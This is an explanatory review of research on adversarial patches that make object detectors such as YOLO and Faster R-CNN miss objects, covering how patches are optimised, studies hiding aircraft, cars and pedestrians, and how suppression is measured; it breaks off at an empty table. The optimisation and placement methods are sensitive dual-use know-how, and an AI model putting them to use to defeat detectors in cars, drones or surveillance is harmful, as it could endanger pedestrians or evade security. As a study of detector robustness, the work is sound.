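# Adversarial patches that suppress the detection of objects they do not cover

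## How a detector finds objects and what an adversarial patch does

An adversarial patch is a region of an image, often a printed square, whose pixels an attacker has computed to make a vision model fail. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that such a patch in one corner of an image can make an object detector miss objects elsewhere in the image, even far from the patch.

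An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels what the box contains. An image classifier has a simpler task, which is to give the whole image one label. A sticker on a wall can affect whether a detector draws a box around a cyclist across the street, even though the detector makes a separate prediction for each place in the image. The reason lies in how the detector computes boxes from pixels.

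### One-stage detectors

YOLO is a family of detectors that go from image to boxes in a single step. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *You Only Look Once*, and the review *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used detectors for driving, robotics and video surveillance. Its core is a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which the value at each position depends on a small neighbourhood of the layer below. These values are the image's features.

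The first version of YOLO divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. Each cell predicts two candidate boxes, 98 in total. For each box, the network outputs a position, a size and a confidence that the box contains an object of any kind and fits it well. For each cell, it also outputs the probability of each category (dog, bus, person and so on), assuming the cell contains an object.

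Lee and Kolter attacked a later version, YOLOv3, which follows the same plan on a larger scale. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes a detector with three grids of different fineness and three candidate boxes per cell. Each box starts from a template of typical size and shape, which the network then shifts and stretches. The network outputs 85 numbers for each box: four for its position and size, eighty for the categories, and one for objectness, the score for whether the box contains any object. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, the grids measure 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, according to the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024). That makes 10,647 candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them on empty background.

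Two steps reduce the many candidate boxes to a handful of detections. First, the detector multiplies each box's objectness by its best category score and discards the box if the product falls below a confidence threshold chosen by the user. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, give 0.25 as the default for YOLOv2 and used 0.1 in their own tests. Second, because several boxes usually land on the same object, the detector keeps the highest-scoring box and drops any other that overlaps it too much. This step, called non-maximum suppression, is a routine part of every detection and is unrelated to the suppression caused by an attack.

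To hide an object, an attacker only has to push its score below the detector's threshold. Suppose a box around a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8. The product is 0.72, so with a threshold of 0.5 the pedestrian appears in the output. If something in the image lowers the objectness to 0.6, the product drops to 0.48 and the detector discards the box. An objectness of 0.6 still means that the box is more likely than not to contain an object, but software that relies on the detector's output, such as a car's planning software, no longer receives a box for the pedestrian.

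### Two-stage detectors

Ren, He and colleagues (2015) introduced Faster R-CNN, which detects objects in two stages. First, a region proposal network searches for places that might hold an object of any kind. It slides a small window over the feature map (the grid of features that the convolutional layers produce) and at each position gives an objectness score to nine template boxes, in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 60 by 40 positions, and so roughly 20,000 template boxes. Removing duplicates leaves about 2,000, and in their main tests only the 300 with the highest scores went on to the second stage.

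The second stage classifies each surviving region. It cuts out the matching part of the feature map, shrinks it to a fixed size and computes a probability for every category and for "background", along with a correction to the box. The detector can therefore miss an object either because the first stage fails to propose a region for it or because the second stage labels a well-placed region as background.

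### One set of features for the whole image

YOLO and Faster R-CNN both run the image through the convolutional layers once and use the result for every box, which matters for distant patches. Their ancestor R-CNN, introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), instead used a separate algorithm to pick out about 2,000 regions per image. It cropped each region, warped it to 227 by 227 pixels and ran it through the network by itself. The crop included only a 16-pixel margin of surroundings, measured after warping.

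In R-CNN, a patch on the far side of the picture cannot alter the category scores of a crop around a pedestrian, because its pixels never enter that calculation. At most it could disturb the earlier search for candidate regions. But processing each crop separately was slow. Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*, reported 47 seconds per image with a large network, and reduced this by computing the features for the whole image before cutting out the regions. By then the layers have already blended each position with its surroundings, so a region's features also carry information from outside it. Girshick notes that the pixels feeding into one region often span the entire image. A later section on receptive fields discusses how much the distant pixels matter.

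Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, make the same distinction between R-CNN and its fast successors, and attribute the danger of distant patches to that difference. The shared computation makes such an attack possible, but it does not explain what the attack exploits.

### How an attacker computes a patch

Research on fooling vision models began with changes to every pixel of an image that were too small to see but changed the model's label. Making them requires control over the whole image, which somebody standing in the street does not have. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) instead replaced one part of the image completely, with no limit on how conspicuous the replacement was. In its demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence.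 When a printed sticker was placed on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. *TPatch* (2024) points out that a patch can be a sticker on an existing object or a free-standing picture such as a poster.

The sticker was also a universal patch, meaning a single patch computed to work on many images, including images not used to compute it. An attacker who wants to fool a camera in the street needs this property because he cannot know in advance what each frame will show.

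In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and all its weights, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes. In a black-box attack he lacks them, so he commonly computes the patch on models he does have and hopes that it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues tested this by computing a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. The patch had to be considerably larger than a white-box attack on a single image requires.

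With white-box access the computation resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The attacker starts with a random or plain black square and pastes it into an image. He runs the detector and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. The same calculus that trains networks then yields the gradient, which gives for each pixel of the patch the direction of change that would raise the loss. He moves every pixel a small step in that direction and repeats, many thousands of times. Lee and Kolter write the step as

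$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J)\big)$$

where δ is the patch, J the loss and α the size of the step. The clipping at the end sets any value below 0 (black) or above 1 (full brightness) back to the nearest limit. This is a form of projected gradient descent, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes as repeated gradient steps, each followed by a return to the set of allowed inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. For an invisible attack the allowed set is a narrow band around the original image. For a patch it is every colour a pixel can have.

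Clipping is necessary because a patch with pixel values outside the valid range is not an image and cannot be printed. Even a clipped patch may not print accurately, because printers reproduce fewer colours than screens. Eykholt and colleagues therefore added a penalty for unprintable colours to their objective.

A patch computed for one exact position and angle tends to stop working when the camera moves. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem with a method called expectation over transformation. At every step, the attacker applies random changes like those expected in the real world, such as a rotation, a different size or dimmer light, before running the model. The attacker then adjusts the pattern so that it works on average over these changes. The paper's best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled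 "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. A wider range of changes generally requires a stronger alteration.

Lee and Kolter applied the method to a flat patch. They varied its side between 80 and 120 pixels in an image of 416 by 416, turned it by up to 10 degrees in the image plane and tilted it by up to 5, scaled its brightness by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6, and let it land anywhere in the picture. Their full objective is

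$$\arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here x is an image, y is the correct list of objects in it, t is a random placement of the patch, A pastes the patch into the image according to t, and h is the detector with weights θ. The attacker looks for the single patch that maximizes the detector's average loss over images and placements. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, and averaging over placements keeps it effective when it moves.

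This objective rewards several kinds of error, not only missed objects. A detector's loss adds up errors in box position, objectness and category, so a patch can raise it by making objects vanish, shifting boxes or causing false detections.

### Why the first patches sat on the object

Eykholt and colleagues tried to make detectors miss a stop sign. They minimized the highest "stop sign" probability in any box of any grid cell, to push it down towards the threshold. They changed only the surface of the sign, using either a poster that covered all of it or stickers confined to two bars. YOLOv2 missed the sign with the poster in 85.6% of video frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors, and the sign with the stickers in 85% and 63.5%. Others pasted patches on people, and Lee and Kolter report that virtually all physical attacks on detectors before theirs overlapped the object.

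Putting the patch on the object was the natural place to start, because the object's own pixels are the most direct evidence for its box and a patch there can disrupt that evidence. A patch on a sign also stays within the grid cells the sign occupies as a car approaches, and it keeps the same size relative to the sign. A patch elsewhere in the scene has neither advantage.

An attacker could not hide objects from a detector simply by placing a patch made for a classifier somewhere in view. A classifier gives one label to the whole picture, so a patch only has to stand out more than everything else in it. Brown and colleagues suspected that their toaster sticker worked this way, and they expected a detector to label the sticker a toaster and still detect everything around it. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues tried the sticker on Faster R-CNN, which still recognised all the objects in the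 scene. They show this with example pictures and give no failure rate, but their explanation is convincing. The detector considers about 20,000 regions, and a patch that dominates one of them does not affect the rest.

The figure somewhat overstates the task, because the attacker only has to defeat the candidate boxes that fit the pedestrian being hidden. But there are usually several of these, and a single box above the threshold is enough for a detection, so Eykholt and colleagues targeted the highest score among all boxes rather than the average.

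Liu and colleagues therefore computed a new patch against the detector itself, with a loss that covers boxes as well as categories, and Lee and Kolter did the same with their simpler objective. The loss includes the boxes around a pedestrian far from the patch, and because those boxes share their features with the rest of the image, a small change to the patch can shift their scores slightly. That is enough to start the optimization, since each step builds on the last. In R-CNN, which processes each crop separately, the gradient from the pedestrian's category scores to a patch outside the crop would be zero.

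## What counts as a patch away from the object

A patch is away from an object when the two share no pixels in the image that reaches the detector. The test has to use the image because the detector receives only a grid of colour values, with no information about which things touch each other in the street.

The pixel test does not depend on whether the patch physically touches the object. A printed board held a metre in front of a pedestrian, directly between the pedestrian and the camera, counts as on the pedestrian because it covers part of them in the picture and so removes some of the evidence for their box. When a drone photographs a car parked on a printed mat from above, the mat counts as away from the car because the whole top of the car is still visible, even though the tyres press on the mat.

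Whether a patch covers an object can change between video frames. As a camera moves past, a poster on a lamp post may at first appear beside a cyclist and then cover her shoulder a moment later. Researchers using video therefore have to check that the patch and object are separate in every frame they count.

A patch can also be inside the detector's box without covering the object. For example, the box around an aircraft seen from above contains a good deal of tarmac between the wings and the tail. The aircraft's outline is a better test than the box of whether a patch is away from the object, because these attacks are meant to leave the object's own appearance unchanged. But a patch on that tarmac is still about as close to the aircraft as it can get without covering it. Most detectors are trained on boxes alone, so their training doesn't mark the tarmac inside the box as irrelevant to the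 label "aircraft".

### Measuring the gap

Checking only whether a patch covers any of a pedestrian's pixels does not distinguish a patch one pixel from the elbow from one at the far end of the picture. An experimenter also needs a measure of distance. Pixels are a poor unit, since 50 pixels is a long way from a pedestrian 25 pixels tall but very little for one who fills the frame. Metres are no better, because a metre spans more of the picture when the camera is close.

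A more useful measure is the gap in multiples of the object's height:

$$d = \frac{g}{h}$$

Here g is the shortest distance between the patch and the object's outline, and h is the object's height, both measured in pixels in the image. A patch 250 pixels from a pedestrian who is 100 pixels tall has a distance of g/h = 2.5. Resizing the image doesn't change this ratio. It also stays roughly the same as the camera approaches, provided the patch and the pedestrian are equally far from the camera.

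Two studies set the patch's distance relative to the object's size. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, placed a patch above each aircraft at a distance proportional to the aircraft's height in the picture. They measured from centre to centre, so the distance includes half the height of the patch and half the height of the aircraft. If a patch is half as tall as the aircraft and the centres are one aircraft height apart, the gap is a quarter of the aircraft's height. Li, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, required a gap of at least 0.2 times the longest side of the largest object's box. In overhead pictures, the longer side of the box is a steadier unit than its height because it changes less when the aircraft turns.

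Describing a placement requires the patch's size as well as its distance from the object, because a large patch can have more effect than a small one from the same spot. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) relied on earlier work for the premise that an attack grows stronger as the patch gets larger and as it moves closer. Comparisons between positions should therefore hold patch size constant, but several of those below do not.

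### Remote, adjacent and surrounding patches

A remote patch has a clear gap between itself and the object it hides. An adjacent patch touches or nearly touches the object's outline without covering it. A surrounding patch encloses the object or lies under it, as the mat lies under the car. One object height is a workable but arbitrary threshold between "nearly touching" and "a clear gap", and the exact threshold matters little if the experimenter reports the size of the gap.

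Surrounding patches belong in their own category because they change more of the background than adjacent patches do. A poster to the left of a car leaves ordinary asphalt along the car's other edges, whereas a patterned mat around the car replaces the background along its whole outline, including the painted lines and kerbs usually found near a parked car.

A patch's position is also separate from its scope, meaning whether it makes the detector miss one object, every object of one category, or everything in the picture. Lee and Kolter computed their corner patch against all the objects in the image at once. The aerial studies gave each target its own patch. If ten aircraft with ten patches all disappear, each patch may have hidden only the aircraft next to it, so the result is not evidence that one patch could hide all ten.

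### Three cases that strain the definitions

In 2019 Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that uses a signboard mounted directly below a stop sign. The board counts as away from the sign because the two share no pixels, even though they share a pole and a driver might see them as one object. It is an adjacent patch because there is almost no gap between them. Many real stop signs have a small plate in the same place, reading, for example, "all way". A detector could therefore have learned to use that area when detecting stop signs, so an attack there need not involve long-distance influence.

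A sticker on the camera lens is harder to classify. Lian and colleagues describe the translucent patch of Zolfi and colleagues (2021) as the first physical attack of this kind, and report that it made a driving system miss a traffic sign. The sticker touches nothing in the scene, but it tints whatever appears behind it, and its edges blur because it is too close to be in focus. Where the tint falls on the sign, it changes the sign's pixels as paint would. A lens sticker therefore counts as a patch on the object unless the experimenter shows that the tint missed the sign.

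In the third case, Li and colleagues made faint changes to a few rectangles of background, all outside the objects' boxes. They grouped nearby objects and gave each group three rectangles, each starting at about 0.2 of the object's size. They placed each rectangle where the gradient was strongest, subject to the minimum gap. Each rectangle could then grow, in steps of 2% of the image's shorter side, for up to 250 rounds. A limit on distortion kept the changes hard to see. The typical change inside the rectangles works out to about 4.5 brightness levels out of 255 for two-stage detectors and about 8 for one-stage detectors.

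The attack was tested on five versions of Faster R-CNN and eight one-stage detectors, using 2,000 everyday photographs. The mAP fell by about 42% in both groups, for example from 70.0 to 36.8 for the largest Faster R-CNN and from 48.3 to 24.5 for SSD, a one-stage detector similar in design to YOLO. Random noise of the same strength in the same rectangles had almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that any background disturbance would have caused the drop.

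Only part of the fall came from missed objects, because the objective also rewarded false alarms and shifted boxes. When Li and colleagues used only the part of the objective that attacks the scores of correct detections, the average mAP fell by about a third for the two-stage detectors (from 61.8 to 41.6) and by about a quarter for the one-stage detectors (from 49.1 to 37.5). For the two-stage detectors, this comes close to suppression in the strict sense, because the attack targeted the region proposal network, which classifies regions only as "object" or "background".

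These rectangles are not adversarial patches in the usual sense, because their distortion is limited. Li and colleagues also computed them separately for each image, and they rarely worked on other detectors. Rectangles computed for one Faster R-CNN lowered another's mAP only from 70.0 to 67.8. A camera could not be expected to record such a pattern if it were printed. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence about detectors than most of the printed attacks, because very small changes off the object were enough to disturb its detection.

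### Patches beside aircraft

An object seen from above appears flat against its background, so it is easy to place a patch beside it without covering it. Most experiments that compare patches on and off the object therefore use aerial images.

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, wanted to hide military aircraft from drones. They attacked YOLOv2 on satellite and aerial photographs, using 2,200 images to compute the patches and 850 to test them. The side of their large patch was a fifth of the side of the aircraft's bounding box. They computed one version to go on the aircraft and another to go next to it, and pasted both digitally. They treated the detector's output on the clean images as correct, so AP started at 100%.

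The patch lowered AP to 5.6% when placed on top of the aircraft, but only to 83.3% when placed next to it. Part of this difference comes from covering the aircraft, since a square of random noise lowered AP to 52.3% on top but left it at 99.0% at the side. The computed pattern lowered AP by about 47 points more than noise did on the aircraft and about 16 points more beside it, an effect about a third as large.

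The 2022 study by Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten detectors and found that YOLOv2 is not typical. The ten included five sizes of YOLOv5 (from n, the smallest, to x) and one detector based on the Swin Transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from different positions. The table gives the AP that remained when they attacked each detector with the patch computed for it, where clean images again count as 100%.

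| Detector | Patch on the aircraft | Random noise on the aircraft | Patch beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 6.3 | 94.2 | 20.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 59.2 | 95.1 | 64.5 |
| YOLOv5n | 83.9 | 94.9 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv5s | 63.6 | 95.2 | 60.7 |
| YOLOv5m | 73.5 | 96.4 | 55.2 |
| YOLOv5l | 72.1 | 96.7 | 54.2 |
| YOLOv5x | 73.9 | 96.6 | 62.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 32.9 | 81.4 | 30.3 |
| SSD | 25.1 | 75.7 | 44.6 |
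| Swin Transformer | 73.6 | 89.1 | 57.9 |

YOLOv2 was again easier to attack with the patch on the aircraft, as were YOLOv3 and SSD. For the other seven detectors, the patch reduced AP more when it was beside the aircraft. On average, 56% of AP remained with the patch on the aircraft and 49% with the patch beside it. The YOLOv5 detectors account for most of the reversal. They still found most aircraft with a patch on top, perhaps because they could recognise them from the uncovered parts.

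The table has no column for random noise beside the aircraft. Lian and colleagues considered this test unnecessary because a patch beside the target covers nothing. But noise could still affect detection by making the surroundings look strange. Adhikari and colleagues found that it lowered YOLOv2's score by only one point, which suggests the effect is small for that detector. These figures don't show how much of YOLOv5n's fall to 39.4% came from the computed pattern and how much came from having any bright square nearby.

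### Strips around a car

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patches, rather than pasted ones, with full-size cars. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had adapted to find cars from above. One patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid around three sides of the car. The strips form a surrounding patch with one side open, and a driver could park between them.

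For each design, they minimized the highest objectness score in the image, with penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes between pixels. They first tested the patches by pasting them into photographs of a side street taken from the tenth floor of a building. They also photographed a car park from a drone, but the cars were parked too close together for the strips to fit without covering neighbouring cars.

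In the digital test, the strips lowered the cars' objectness by 81% on average, compared with 71% for the roof patch. Random patterns of the same shapes lowered it by 22% and 29%, respectively. When Du and colleagues added artificial rain, snow and fog to the test images, the strips still did better, with a reduction of 71% compared with 62% for the roof patch. The strips also covered a larger area (1.9 square metres, compared with 1.0), so position may not be the only reason they did better.

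With printed patches, the order reversed, and the roof patch worked better than the strips. Du and colleagues filmed the same cars with and without patches and compared the average objectness scores. For a grey car in the sun, the average score with the roof patch was 25% of the score without a patch, and with the strips it was 43%. For a white car, the figures were 29% and 75%. Narrow strips may lose more of their pattern than a broad sheet when filmed from 40 metres up, but the experiment did not test this.

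The white car's result is weak evidence for an attack. Its objectness score fell by 25%, but random strips in the digital test lowered the average car's score by 22%. The filmed comparison used a car without strips, so it cannot separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of printed paper in general. After a 25% loss, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still score about 0.67, well above the threshold of 0.5 that Du and colleagues used to collect their detections. The grey car's loss of 57% is much harder to explain by random patterns. In the strongest example they illustrate, the strips reduced a car's score from 0.914 to 0.288, which is enough to remove it from the output.

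### Backgrounds with the aircraft's shape cut out

The strips left a margin of ordinary ground between the pattern and the car. Lian and colleagues removed the margin in 2023 with a printed background that runs right up to the aircraft's outline. They photographed a model aircraft on black, extracted its shape automatically and let the computation change only the pixels outside that shape:

$$p = p_0 \odot M_{\text{aircraft}} + p^{*} \odot (1 - M_{\text{aircraft}})$$

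The mask M is 1 on the aircraft and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. p₀ is the photograph of the model, and p* is the pattern being computed. The result p is a square tile that shows an unaltered aircraft on an adversarial background.

Laying the background under the real aircraft in the training photographs failed because those aircraft differed from the model aircraft in shape and angle, so the pattern covered parts of them. Lian and colleagues instead pasted the whole tile beside each real aircraft and trained the pattern to lower the average objectness of all the aircraft the detector found, including the one in the tile. This trained the pattern to hide both the aircraft it surrounds and the one beside it.

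Their two sets of tests use different placements, which makes the results easy to misread. In the digital tests the tile lay beside the real aircraft, as it had during training, so it was an adjacent patch. It was weaker on average than the 2022 patches in the same position. Across ten detectors attacked with their own patterns, an average of about 60% of AP remained, compared with 49% for the 2022 patches. The new pattern did better only on Faster R-CNN and SSD. One disadvantage was the picture of the aircraft, which left less room on the tile for the pattern.

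In the physical tests, 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400 stood on the printed patterns, which now served as surrounding patches. Lian and colleagues averaged the confidence of the 18 detections, counting anything below 0.2 as zero. Ten of the twenty detectors, including SSD, YOLOv2 and the smallest YOLOv5, found none of the aircraft when attacked with patterns made for them. Average confidence fell from 0.996 without a patch to 0.264 for Faster R-CNN, and from 0.998 to 0.022 for the Swin Transformer detector. The attack also worked when the lighting and camera angle changed.

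Patches on the aircraft were much less effective in the same scene. With the 2022 patches, average confidence was 0.503 for Faster R-CNN and 0.867 for the Swin Transformer detector. The same patches hardly worked when placed beside the model aircraft. Average confidence stayed at or above 0.6 on all sixteen detectors with detailed results, although these patches had lowered AP considerably in digital tests. The strips around the white car also had good digital results and poor physical ones.

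The comparison with patches on the aircraft again involves a difference in size as well as position, since the background was at least as large as the aircraft and the patches on top were small. Lian and colleagues partly addressed this by placing the 2022 patches in the same position and at the same size as their own background, and the detections hardly changed. So a large, colourful sheet under an aircraft is not enough to hide it, and the pattern matters. The result also means the 2022 patches did not fail in the physical tests merely because they were too far away.

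*Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on the same attack, shows how well the pattern transfers. A background computed only for YOLOv5 lowered the average confidence of Faster R-CNN to 0.128, compared with 0.264 for the background computed for Faster R-CNN itself. For the Swin Transformer detector, the two backgrounds gave almost equal results, at 0.029 and 0.022. A transferred attack rarely beats a white-box attack, and with only 18 models the order may be partly luck. But the low figures for both detectors suggest that the pattern disturbs something different detectors have in common.

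Not every pattern transferred to other detectors. The background computed for YOLOv2 hid every aircraft from YOLOv2 but left the average confidence of most YOLOv5 versions near 0.9. Lian and colleagues suggest that a weak detector provides too little information to compute an effective pattern. Their tests used model aircraft a few centimetres long on a printed sheet. A real airliner would need a sheet larger than itself, which none of these studies has tried.

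### Long-range influence and immediate surroundings

None of the aerial experiments tests whether a patch can hide an object several object heights away. The strips around the car and the cut-out backgrounds are surrounding patches, and the squares next to aircraft are adjacent or nearly adjacent. The results show that detectors use an object's immediate surroundings as well as the object. That is a weaker claim than long-range influence, and a less surprising one, because a detector needs the pixels just outside an aircraft's outline to locate its edges, and the boxes used in training already include some of that ground.

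The signboard below the stop sign falls into the same group. The lens sticker may be tinting the sign, so it can't be used as evidence about distance. The faint rectangles of Li and colleagues come closer to a test of distance, because their rule kept the starting positions clear of every object and their noise control was sound. But a minimum gap of 0.2 allows a rectangle only 20 pixels from a pedestrian 100 pixels tall, and the search favoured positions where the gradient was strongest, which are likely to be near the objects.

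Only patches positioned independently of the objects can provide evidence that a patch influences detection from several object heights away. The corner patches used by Lee and Kolter, and by Liu and colleagues, are positioned this way.

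## What counts as a suppressed detection

Lee and Kolter judged their corner patches by the fall in mAP, the standard score for object detectors, as did Liu and colleagues. Suppression has a narrower meaning, which is that the detector misses an object it would have found without the attack. A patch can lower mAP a lot without suppressing any detections.

### Four events that lower the score

A detector that finds a pedestrian in a clean image may get a lower evaluation score once a patch is in view for several reasons. It may no longer produce a box around her that passes the confidence threshold. It may still draw the box but label her "dog". The patch may cover her, in which case a blank sheet of cardboard would have hidden her just as well. Or the detector may still find her but also report confident false alarms elsewhere, often on the patch itself.

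How much relabelling matters depends on the system. A car would probably brake for a person labelled "dog", but a camera that counts people would miss her. Attacks that lower only the category scores, such as that of Saha and colleagues, are especially likely to cause relabelling because they do not target objectness. The wrong label can also appear on an extra box while the correct one remains. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of attackers who tamper with a detector's training data, therefore also measures how often the detector still finds the object under its true label.

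A fall in mAP does not show whether a detector missed objects, mislabelled them or reported false ones. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked a YOLOv3 detector in these three ways, using faint changes to the whole image rather than a patch. The detector's mAP fell from 83.43% on clean images to 0.31% when the attack made objects vanish, and to 1.41% when it filled the image with false objects. When the attack changed objects' labels, mAP fell to 4.58% or 1.73%, depending on which wrong label it aimed for.

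A single patch can also cause several of these events at once. With the patch from *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which targets radar images, a detector missed 41% of the objects and produced about one false alarm per image.

### How average precision works

Average precision (AP) scores one category at a time. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation. A detection is correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps the object's true box enough, usually with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Each object can match only one detection, and every unmatched detection counts as a false alarm.

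The evaluator then pools the detections from all the images, sorts them by confidence and works down the list. At each place in the list, two fractions describe the detections so far:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T}{T + F} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{T}{N}$$

T and F are the numbers of correct detections and false alarms up to that place, and N is the number of objects in the category. Precision is therefore the share of those detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve after interpolation, which replaces the precision at each recall with the highest precision at that recall or any higher recall. mAP is the mean of AP over all categories.

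For example, a detector might find all four objects in a category on clean images with no false alarms, so AP is 1. A patch might then add four false alarms, each with higher confidence than any real detection.

| Place in the list | Detection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | four false alarms | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | correct | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 6 | correct | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 7 | correct | 0.43 | 0.75 |
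| 8 | correct | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The detector still finds every object, but AP is 0.5 because the highest precision, 0.5, comes at full recall and interpolation extends it to the whole curve.

Now suppose the patch makes the detector miss two of the four objects and causes no false alarms. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, and the curve ends there because the detector finds only two of the objects. AP is again 0.5.

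Bolya and colleagues distinguish such cases by correcting one kind of error and recomputing AP. Deleting all the false alarms raises AP from 0.5 to 1 in the first example and leaves it at 0.5 in the second. Removing the missed objects from the object count does the reverse.

The value of AP also depends on how the evaluator measures the area under the curve. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) notes that the 2007 edition of Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 categories, samples the curve at 11 levels of recall (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1). With two objects lost, precision is 1 at six of those levels, so AP is 6/11, or about 0.55. With four false alarms, AP stays at 0.5.

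False alarms lower AP only if they rank above correct detections, and only in the category whose label they carry. A hundred low-confidence false alarms ranked below every correct detection would leave an AP of 1 unchanged. A patch that the detector labels "tv" with near certainty can greatly lower the AP for televisions but does not affect the AP for horses.

### Boxes that no longer fit

A detector can find part of an object and still fail the IoU test. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which a patch on each pedestrian brought mAP close to zero, although the detector missed nobody completely. In some images, several smaller boxes replaced the single box around a person, and none of them overlapped the true box by half. In others, one box remained but covered only the upper body. The standard calculation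 counts all these people as missed, even though a car could still brake in response to the remaining boxes.

Cao and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which a pedestrian counts as hidden only if no box overlaps her at all. An attack on an image succeeds if it hides at least one pedestrian. They took a patch that earlier work had computed on YOLOv2 and tried it on YOLOv3. By the usual IoU test, the detector missed 52% of the people, but only 36% of the images contained a person whom it had missed completely. Because the first figure is a percentage of people and the second a percentage of images, the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the IoU test overstates the patch's effect.

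In a crowd, the strict test can also understate an attack, because a neighbour's box that overlaps the edge of a pedestrian the detector missed counts as a detection of that pedestrian. These patches were also placed on the pedestrians themselves. A remote patch leaves a person's own pixels unchanged and may break up boxes more or less often than one placed on the person.

### DPatch

DPatch, developed by Liu and colleagues, is by default a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top-left corner of the image, though some versions are only 20 by 20. To compute it, they gave the detector false labels that listed only one object, located exactly where the patch was. They adjusted the patch's pixels to bring the detector's output closer to these labels. If the output matched them perfectly, the detector would report only the patch.

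In the targeted version, the false key labels the patch with a category such as "tv" or "cow". In the untargeted version, it labels the patch 0, which stands for no category. In the paper, the equation for the untargeted version instead describes raising the detector's loss on the real objects, but the account of the training uses the false key for both versions.

On Pascal VOC 2007, an untargeted patch lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 2.90%, and a patch targeted at "tv" lowered it to 0.98%. Patches also worked on detectors other than the one used to compute them. A patch computed on YOLO lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 1.72%. A patch computed on a different set of photographs lowered it only to 28.00%.

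Some of the figures do not agree. In the text, the untargeted patch reduces Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0, not 2.90%. Liu and colleagues give YOLO's mAP with the untargeted patch as 0.00, but their 20 category scores average 3.4%, the figure Lee and Kolter quote from them. The category scores for the "tv" patch on Faster R-CNN average 1.44%, not 0.98%. None of these discrepancies changes the finding that mAP collapsed.

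False alarms could account for most of the drop in AP for the "tv" category. Televisions appear in 255 of the 4,952 test images. If the detector reported a false television on the patch in every image, with more confidence than any real one, AP for televisions could not exceed roughly 5%, even if the detector found every real television. But false televisions cannot lower the scores for the other 19 categories. AP for aeroplanes, for example, fell from 74.80% to 0.02%, so the detector must have lost the aeroplanes, relabelled them or badly misplaced their boxes.

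Dogs, people and sofas each score exactly 9.09%, or 1/11. The score averages precision over 11 levels of recall, so a category gets 1/11 when its most confident detection is correct and precision is practically zero at every level above the lowest. That normally means the detector found fewer than a tenth of that category's objects.

The attack may still be relabelling objects rather than suppressing their detection. In one of Liu and colleagues' example images, YOLO under attack labels a bicycle as a sofa and a person, and they describe the objects in a targeted attack as misclassified into the target category.

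They also claim that the patch's location does not matter, based on a test on Faster R-CNN with a 20-by-20 patch targeted at "bike". mAP was 25.14% with the patch in a fixed position and 25.51% with it in random positions. This was one of their weaker patches, and they report no such comparison for the "tv" and "cow" patches that brought mAP below 1%. An average over random positions also mixes objects close to the patch with objects far from it. If the patch hid only nearby objects, moving it would change which objects disappeared but might leave the average almost the same.

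### The retest with valid pixels

More seriously, Lee and Kolter found that Liu and colleagues never clipped their patches to valid pixel values, so the patches could not be printed. The first layer of a convolutional network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so an unclipped pixel ten times as bright as white has ten times the influence.

They therefore recomputed the untargeted DPatch against YOLOv3, with and without clipping, on photographs from COCO, a dataset with 80 categories. The table gives mAP at three confidence thresholds.

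| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch, unclipped | DPatch, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
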